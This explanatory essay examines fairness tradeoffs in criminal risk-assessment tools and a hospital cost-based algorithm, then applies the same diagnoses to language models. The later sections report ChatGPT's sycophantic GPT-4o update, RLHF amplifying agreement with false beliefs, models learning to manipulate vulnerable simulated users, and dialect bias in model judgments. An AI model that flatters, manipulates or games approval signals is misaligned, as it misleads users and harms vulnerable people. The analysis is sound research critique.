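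A court that limits the number of false positives in a group should detain that group's riskiest members, because this prevents more crime for the same number of false positives. If each reoffender would commit one crime, detaining 100 people with a 20% risk prevents 20 crimes and holds 80 people needlessly. Detaining 200 people with a 60% risk also holds 80 people needlessly but prevents 120 crimes.

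To estimate the tradeoffs, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a new model on data from 3,377 Broward County defendants, leaving out race. The model predicted whether a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. Each detention rule had to detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. With a single risk threshold for all defendants, the court would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, with false positive rates of 32% and 14%.

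| Constraint | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Predictive equality | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional statistical parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means only that the single threshold would have released the person. If the court still detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, equalizing false positive rates would mean replacing 42 of those detained with lower-risk people. The court would release some Black defendants and jail the same number of white defendants.

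These losses are harder to dismiss than losses measured by any new arrest. For reported violence, police seem to arrest white offenders at least as often as Black offenders, so arrests for violence probably don't exaggerate Black defendants' relative risk. The exact percentages are less certain because the researchers kept everyone with a violent arrest within two years but required two full years outside custody from everyone else. Their data may therefore share the flaw Barenstein found in ProPublica's.

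*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies and Goel, argues that formal fairness rules can also harm the people they are meant to protect. For instance, a rule against using sex as an input would stop courts from correcting scores that overstate women's risk. Some places, including Wisconsin, have made this correction by adopting separate tools for women. The 2023 version, written with three co-authors, argues that common fairness definitions typically lead to policies that are Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal. In its example, a college that follows such a definition admits a class that is less diverse and less academically prepared than one it could have admitted otherwise.

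A court could apply the same reasoning by deciding how much it values jailing fewer Black defendants and weighing that directly against public safety. Equal false positive rates are a poor substitute for that goal, since a court can reach them by jailing more harmless white defendants. Pursuing the goal directly would still mean giving up some public safety, but the court could separate that loss from the harm caused by a badly chosen rule.

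### Training only on white defendants

Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, tried to build a tool that critics would accept, whether or not the critics' claims of bias were true. They reasoned that if the justice system favours white people, a model trained only on white defendants would extend that advantage to everyone. They had data on 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area, about two-thirds of them Black. They dropped juvenile arrests and arrests for minor offences such as loitering, where police have the most discretion.

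The model forecast one of three outcomes for each defendant: no new arrest, a non-violent arrest or a violent arrest. When it was trained on all defendants, it forecast a violent arrest for 12% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants. Training it only on white defendants lowered the figure for white defendants to 9% and hardly changed its accuracy for them. Forecasts of no arrest were wrong 30% of the time instead of 32%, and forecasts of a violent arrest were wrong 82% of the time instead of 79%.

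However, the published counts are inconsistent. Berk and Elzarka report that 7% of white and 11% of Black defendants had a violent arrest, but the counts in their test of the model trained on everyone give 10.1% and 10.4%. That test included about 48,000 white defendants, far too many for chance to explain the difference. Both groups look like random samples of all defendants, perhaps because of a mistake in sorting them by race. The equal forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the ordinary model was fair, and the drop from 12% to 9% may come partly from comparing different people.

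The method also changes only the weights, so a Black defendant's longer record still counts in the model. Berk and Elzarka recognise this and propose further adjustments. If the records reflect unequal policing, weights learned from white defendants could even make matters worse. Where police are more likely to make an arrest for a Black defendant's crime, a Black defendant has probably committed fewer crimes than a white defendant with the same record, but a model trained on white defendants would treat the two as equally risky.

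### The claim that fairness costs little

In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reject the idea that fairer scores lead to more crime. They argue that the apparent loss of accuracy comes from measuring it against biased arrests. They also claim that race causes higher COMPAS scores and that ordinary models enlarge the racial gap in their data.

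The article uses three methods to estimate the effect of race on the scores. The first weights defendants so that the Black and non-Black groups have the same mix of recorded traits. If Black defendants are younger, for example, young Black defendants count for less. The second matches Black defendants with similar people of other races and discards anyone without a match. The third, called a causal forest, uses many decision trees to sort defendants into similar groups and compares scores within each group. According to the article, Black defendants' scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people.

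The people compared may not be "otherwise similar." The article says it controls for criminal history, but its list of variables contains no prior arrests, prior convictions or current charge. The list does include age, sex, marital status, custody status and the recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score itself. No causal method can balance a trait that is missing from the data, so the gap may come from differences in criminal record, much as differences in age may explain part of the gap in ProPublica's comparison.

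The estimate could still describe the combined effect of everything that goes with being Black in Broward County, including more contact with the police, so it doesn't show that COMPAS gives different scores to people with the same record. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the estimates run from 0.124 to 0.190 without a stated unit. If they refer to the chance of a high-risk flag, that chance is 12 to 19 percentage points higher, which is different from scores being 12% to 19% higher.

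The claim about enlarging the gap depends on whether the data were used to train COMPAS. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call ProPublica's file the COMPAS "training dataset", but it contains scores that COMPAS had already produced, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the tool was not trained specifically for Broward County. A model trained on these scores learns to imitate COMPAS. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the file, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

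Turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers can produce an increase like this. Suppose COMPAS gives a high score to 60% of people with one set of recorded traits and 30% of people with another. A model that predicts the more likely answer for each person will label everyone in the first set high risk and nobody in the second. The gap grows from 30 percentage points to 100, even though the model estimated both probabilities correctly. The result is a good reason for caution with yes-or-no predictions, but it doesn't show that COMPAS enlarged a gap in its own training data.

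### What the accuracy figures measure

To test the cost of fairness, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used a second ProPublica file that records new arrests, after correcting for Barenstein's error. They compared a standard model with one constrained to flag Black and other defendants at equal rates, and then ran a similar comparison for equal error rates. The table combines their counts for 621 Black defendants and 623 others. (Their tables call a low-risk prediction "positive", so the counts here follow the usual meaning of a flag.)

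| | Standard model, first run | Equal flag rates | Standard model, second run | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged | 218 | 14 | 296 | 156 |
| Other defendants flagged | 82 | 9 | 135 | 63 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 231 | 421 | 151 | 261 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 90 | 3 | 141 | 39 |
| Correct predictions | 74% | 66% | 77% | 76% |

The model with equal flag rates equalized them by flagging almost nobody. It missed 421 of the 441 people with a new arrest, and it was right about as often as a rule that flags no one, which would be correct 65% of the time. A county might have good reasons to release nearly everyone, but it could do that without a model.

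The other constraint reduced accuracy less, by about one percentage point, but the constrained model flagged half as many people as the standard one. It missed 110 more people with a new arrest and wrongly flagged 102 fewer people without one. Because the accuracy figure counts both mistakes equally, these changes almost cancelled out. The 2017 analysis avoided this problem by holding the number of detentions fixed. The constraint also failed to equalize the error rates. The false positive rate was still 8% for Black defendants and 3% for others, and the false negative rates were 51% and 72%.

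Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main argument does not depend on these figures. If arrests exaggerate Black defendants' risk, a constraint that lowers their scores could bring the predictions closer to actual crime, as in the example of the two groups. They accept that a constraint could also overcorrect. Equal flag rates would be about the right correction if the groups had the same true risk, which is more plausible for drug possession than for violence. The article does not measure how much arrests distort the groups' risk, so it shows only that a constraint could avoid reducing accuracy.

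Their evidence from mortgages has a similar weakness. An earlier study by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou trained a model on 2019 US mortgage applications. A fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants the model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, and the number of other applicants from 148,611 to 157,679. Overall accuracy fell by about three percentage points. But the model was trained to predict whether a lender had approved the application, not whether the borrower repaid. Accuracy therefore measured agreement with the lenders whose bias the constraint was supposed to correct, and the study cannot show whether the extra loans would have been repaid.

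Arnold and colleagues' New York model is better evidence that scores can be corrected with little loss of accuracy, because it kept almost all of its gain in accuracy when they removed its racial gap.

### Equally accurate models

A developer may be able to reduce the gap without losing any measurable accuracy, because many different models can predict equally well. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Suppose two models each predict correctly for 70 of 100 defendants. Their errors could fall on the same 30 people, in which case all their predictions match, or on entirely different people, in which case their predictions differ for 60 of the 100. Whether those 60 defendants are flagged then depends on which model the county bought.

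This does not necessarily contradict the proof that a single threshold is best, because the proof assumes that the court knows everyone's exact risk, while real models only estimate it. Small departures from the best rule also lead to few additional crimes. Detaining someone with a 49% risk instead of someone with a 51% risk leads to an average of 0.02 more crimes, while detaining someone with a 30% risk instead of someone with a 70% risk leads to 0.4 more. A developer can therefore often narrow a gap with little increase in crime by changing decisions near the threshold, but closing it completely may require changes much further away.

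Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model produces a racial disparity, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists. They want the law to require companies to make a reasonable search for such alternatives, because developers are in the best position to search but have little reason to if they are responsible only for alternatives they have already found. An alternative may still leave some of the disparity, and only testing can show how much.

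Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, carried out such a search for RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. It informs decisions about parole and prison conditions. They used records of 17,542 releases and counted people as reoffending only if they returned to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release, which is a stricter label than arrest. They compared groups by age, sex and nationality, not race.

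Researchers first looked for an accurate points-based model. Then, among models whose error was within one percentage point of that model's, they searched for those with the smallest gaps in error rates. This produced 78 models with quite different weights, but two models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people in the test. Most disagreements involved people near the threshold.

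Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the 78 models produces. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases in the defendant's favour. Castillo (2026) put it as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". The table shows the results for people released in 2019. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct predictions among people who returned to prison and the share among those who did not.

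| | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55% | 5% | 84% | 7.5 points |
| New points-based model | 70% | 43% | 17% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71% | 28% | 31% | 0.5 points |

The lowest-score policy did not reduce balanced accuracy, but it changed the mix of errors. For every 1,000 people released, of whom about 290 returned to prison, the policy would wrongly flag about 108 fewer people than the new points-based model and miss about 41 more who returned. Singh and Castillo acknowledge that the additional misses harm public safety, but they think the institution should resolve doubt in the person's favor because a high score can keep someone in prison.

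The policy is lenient only in comparison with the other new models. With it, Catalonia would catch many more of the people who return to prison, but it would wrongly flag 28% of those who do not, up from 5% with RisCanvi. The half-point gap between groups is also less certain than it looks, since the gap was 14 points in the larger training data.

A court could get some of the same leniency by raising the threshold of a single model, which would be easier to explain to a prisoner than a choice among 78 models. Before adopting either approach, the court should compare them at the same number of flags, because a model can appear fairer simply by flagging fewer people. It should also repeat the comparison with different labels, such as missed court dates and arrests for violent crimes. If a fairer model loses accuracy only when the label includes drug arrests, the loss may come from how police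 enforce drug laws. If it also loses accuracy on serious violence, the court has to decide whether the smaller racial gap is worth the additional victims.

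## Applying the diagnoses to other learned systems

Hospitals, employers and technology companies also use systems that learn from past records or from people's ratings. When one of these systems behaves badly, its owners can check each of the five explanations for racial gaps in risk scores. They should start with the label, meaning the recorded outcome, because most of the other checks rely on it and can mislead if it is wrong.

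| Question | Data needed | Result that would confirm the problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label measure the real goal? | A second measure of the goal that does not share the label's faults | Groups with the same score differ on the second measure | Train on a better label |
| Are the records distorted or incomplete? | How people made the records, and estimates of any missing outcomes | The gap or the errors change once the records are corrected | Correct the inputs and estimate the missing outcomes |
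| Do people use the output unequally? | The output, the recommendation and the final decision in each case | Decisions differ between groups with the same output | Change the recommendations or the rules for overrides |
| Do the groups differ in the outcome itself? | Outcome rates by group, using a label that passed the first check | The rates differ, and the scores match them in each group | Change what a high score leads to |
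| Do two fairness measures conflict? | Base rates, error rates and calibration by group | The base rates differ, and the system meets one measure but fails the other | Have an accountable body choose the measure |

Fixing the wrong cause can waste years. For example, more data of the same kind only makes a model better at predicting a faulty label, and retraining does not stop judges from overriding a tool selectively.

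Some misplaced repairs also do harm. If the label is the problem but a court blames its judges and makes the scores binding, judges can no longer correct bad scores. If the records are accurate, deleting convictions from them throws away useful information. If two groups differ in their risk of violence, forcing equal detention rates means jailing some lower-risk people in place of higher-risk ones. Officials who choose a fairness measure before checking the label may get a score that meets the measure but predicts the wrong outcome.

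Several causes can operate at once, so it is best to change one thing at a time and measure the gap again after each change.

### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a typical one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

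Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

The developer had trained the tool to predict patients' medical costs, and it did that well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had medical costs of $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found them well calibrated. But Black patients had costs $1,801 lower per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons for the gap, such as difficulty getting transport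 or time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

To test the diagnosis, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
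| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Retraining on the hospital's own patients did not help while the label was still total cost. Changing the label to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which would matter if the programme were meant to save money. But the evidence suggests that these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and do not reduce costs overall.

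A better-known figure from the same study, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not from changing the label. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. It used patients' actual illnesses, which a model can only predict, so the rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

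The doctors' decisions explain little of the gap. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the tool's error. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%. The hospital could therefore have fixed much of the problem while keeping the original score, but it would have needed a separate prediction of illness.

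The tool's developer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the rest of the model the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the study appeared, they were working on a better version they hoped to include in a future release. The 84% comes from a test on the company's data, so it does not show how many more Black patients went on to get help.

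The new label is also imperfect. People with less access to doctors may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of recorded conditions could still understate Black patients' needs. And the sickest patients are not always the ones a programme helps most.

Even so, this is the clearest confirmed case of a faulty label, because the hospital had diagnoses and laboratory results to compare with the costs. Courts have no equivalent record of the crimes defendants commit without being caught, so a faulty label is harder to confirm in risk-assessment tools.

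### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, much more flattering. The updated chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

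OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes failures in training and testing a model update and in deciding to release it. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and it becomes more likely to write answers like the highly rated ones. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

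The company's pre-release tests did not include one for sycophancy. Its general tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and a small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But that trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured approval, much as the new training signal did. If users approve of flattery, such a trial will make a flattering model look like an improvement. The mortgage study had the same weakness when it measured accuracy by agreement with lenders' past decisions.

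Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the results from users were good, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' doubts were useful because they concerned a fault that no test measured. By contrast, most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Neither case supports a general rule about whether to trust people or measurements.

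OpenAI's account is consistent with a faulty label, with users' approval used as a proxy for good advice. It does not confirm one, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious experiment. The thumbs data may also be unrepresentative, since users choose whether to rate a response.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. These steps should help it catch a flattering model, but they would not stop the training from producing one. OpenAI's first statement also promised changes to the training itself. The company also planned to let volunteers try models early, which could repeat the original mistake if it mainly asks them whether they like the model.

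### Approval as a training target

Later research supports the idea that approval is a poor measure of good advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong. On average, the models' responses contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

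The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. People who talked to the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher in quality. They also became 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. No independent judge had decided who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. But a company that trained on these ratings would have rewarded the sycophantic chatbot either way.

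*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small preference for agreement can grow during training. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before this training, the chatbot agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Let q be the chance that a rater prefers an agreeing answer to a correcting one. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn the same reward and so do all correcting answers, their equations give:

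odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (q/(1 − q))^β

The number β measures how strongly the training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards.

| Strength of training, β | Chatbot agrees, if q is 60% | Chatbot agrees, if q is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 3 | 46% | 7% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |

Strong training more than triples the chatbot's rate of agreeing with the false belief when 60% of raters prefer agreement, and almost eliminates such agreement when 40% do. More comparisons from similar raters would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not change the result.

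Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement higher than correction. They had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

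*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can fix sycophancy, because the problem is the kind of signal rather than the quantity. That is true of more data from the same raters, but too pessimistic about preference data in general. In Shapira and colleagues' test, the correction received the higher reward on most questions. Raters who had time to check the facts might do better still.

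Developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correctness directly when a computer can check it, as with a mathematical proof or a program. For other tasks, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the chatbot agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the chatbot as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. The penalty would also not remove any sycophancy the chatbot had before training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is often implicit.

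Feedback may also be worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because someone with a false belief would tend to prefer answers that agree with it. This is untested, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who asked the questions.

Average user ratings can hide harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Real users may react differently, but the result is a reason to test models separately on easily influenced users, much as an audit of a risk-assessment tool checks each racial group.

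### Dialect and criminal judgments

Language models can also treat people differently by race when nobody mentions race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models short texts in either African American English or standard American English. In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit someone accused of an unspecified crime, with the text as the only evidence. They convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the speakers of standard American English. In another experiment, the person had committed first-degree murder, and the models had to choose between life in prison and the death penalty. They chose death for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the speakers of standard American English.

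Some of the texts were translations of each other, and others differed in content. The percentages combine both kinds, which had similar results. The newest model studied was GPT-4, now several generations old.

More recent models still react to dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about pairs of texts with the same meaning. On average, the models called the African American English texts professional 77 percentage points less often than their counterparts, and angry 15 points more often.

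Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that dialect bias grew when models rated two versions of a message together instead of separately. This matters for any court or employer that asks a model to rank people. Training a model to give both versions the same rating reduced the bias for some traits, but the reduction did not consistently carry over to side-by-side comparisons.

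Neither study repeated Hofmann and colleagues' trials, so the size of the conviction gap in current models is unknown. Other recent work tests criminal or disciplinary judgments, but not dialect. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) found that language models were biased against Black girls compared with white girls in scenarios about presumed guilt and harsher consequences, though the size of the bias varied between models. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 leading models play jurors with assigned backgrounds in 432,000 decisions. The simulated jurors were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was the opposite of their own. This shows that the models can imitate a biased juror, but it is weaker evidence of how they judge without an assigned role.

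Courts have a practical reason to find out whether these diagnoses apply to language models. *Judge AI* (2026) reports that some judges and arbitrators already use general-purpose language models, even though one such model did worse than the judges in the Dane County trial.

The evidence points most strongly to the records, which here are the web pages and other text the models learn from. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. The dialect stereotypes were about equally strong in both, so they probably came from the earlier training on text. The researchers note that this text includes mocking imitations of African American English. But the comparison involves only two models, which may differ in other ways. A firmer test would train two otherwise identical models, one on text without the mockery and stereotypes,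 and compare their judgments.

Human feedback may help preserve the bias. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models on the same material in both dialects. Haq and Saldías (2026) summarise this research in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They report that reward models are about 4% less accurate on average for African American English and often score it lower. They also report that the dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it.

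Training models on more text in African American English could help them understand its speakers, but may not make the models fairer. In Hofmann and colleagues' tests, larger models processed the dialect better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. Developers would have to consider how the added text describes those speakers, as well as how much of it there is.

Human feedback had made GPT-3.5's statements about African Americans more favourable without improving its responses to African American English. Törnberg found a similar split in hiring. All 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more employable than people with white names, but rated the writer less employable when the same text was in African American English. Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias auditors can most easily see. A court that tested a model only by changing defendants' names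 could therefore conclude that the model was fair, or even that it favoured Black defendants.

### Where the comparison fails

The fairness theorems do not apply to sycophancy because they concern scores that predict a recorded outcome for groups with different base rates. A chatbot that flatters everyone may treat all groups alike, and its answers are not probabilities that anyone can check for calibration. Even a single conversation may have no agreed outcome. Cheng and colleagues point out that questions about personal life have no ground truth, so a developer has to decide what good advice is before looking for a better label.

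Training also works differently. A risk-assessment tool learns from a fixed set of past arrests, and its predictions roughly reproduce the bias in those arrests. A chatbot in training produces its own answers and moves towards whichever ones earn the most reward. Training can therefore amplify a small fault in the reward, as in the example where agreement rose from 20% to 65%, so it is important to check both whether the label is right and how strongly training pushes the chatbot towards it.

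Language models are easier to diagnose than courts in one respect. A researcher can give a model the same statement in two dialects thousands of times, but nobody can rerun a bail hearing with only the defendant's race changed. If the model's answers differ systematically between the dialects, the dialect caused the difference. The researcher can establish this without knowing whether the defendant was guilty.

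The theorems apply again if a court asks a language model to estimate a defendant's chance of rearrest. The answer is a risk score that can be checked against rearrest records, so, like COMPAS scores, it cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once.
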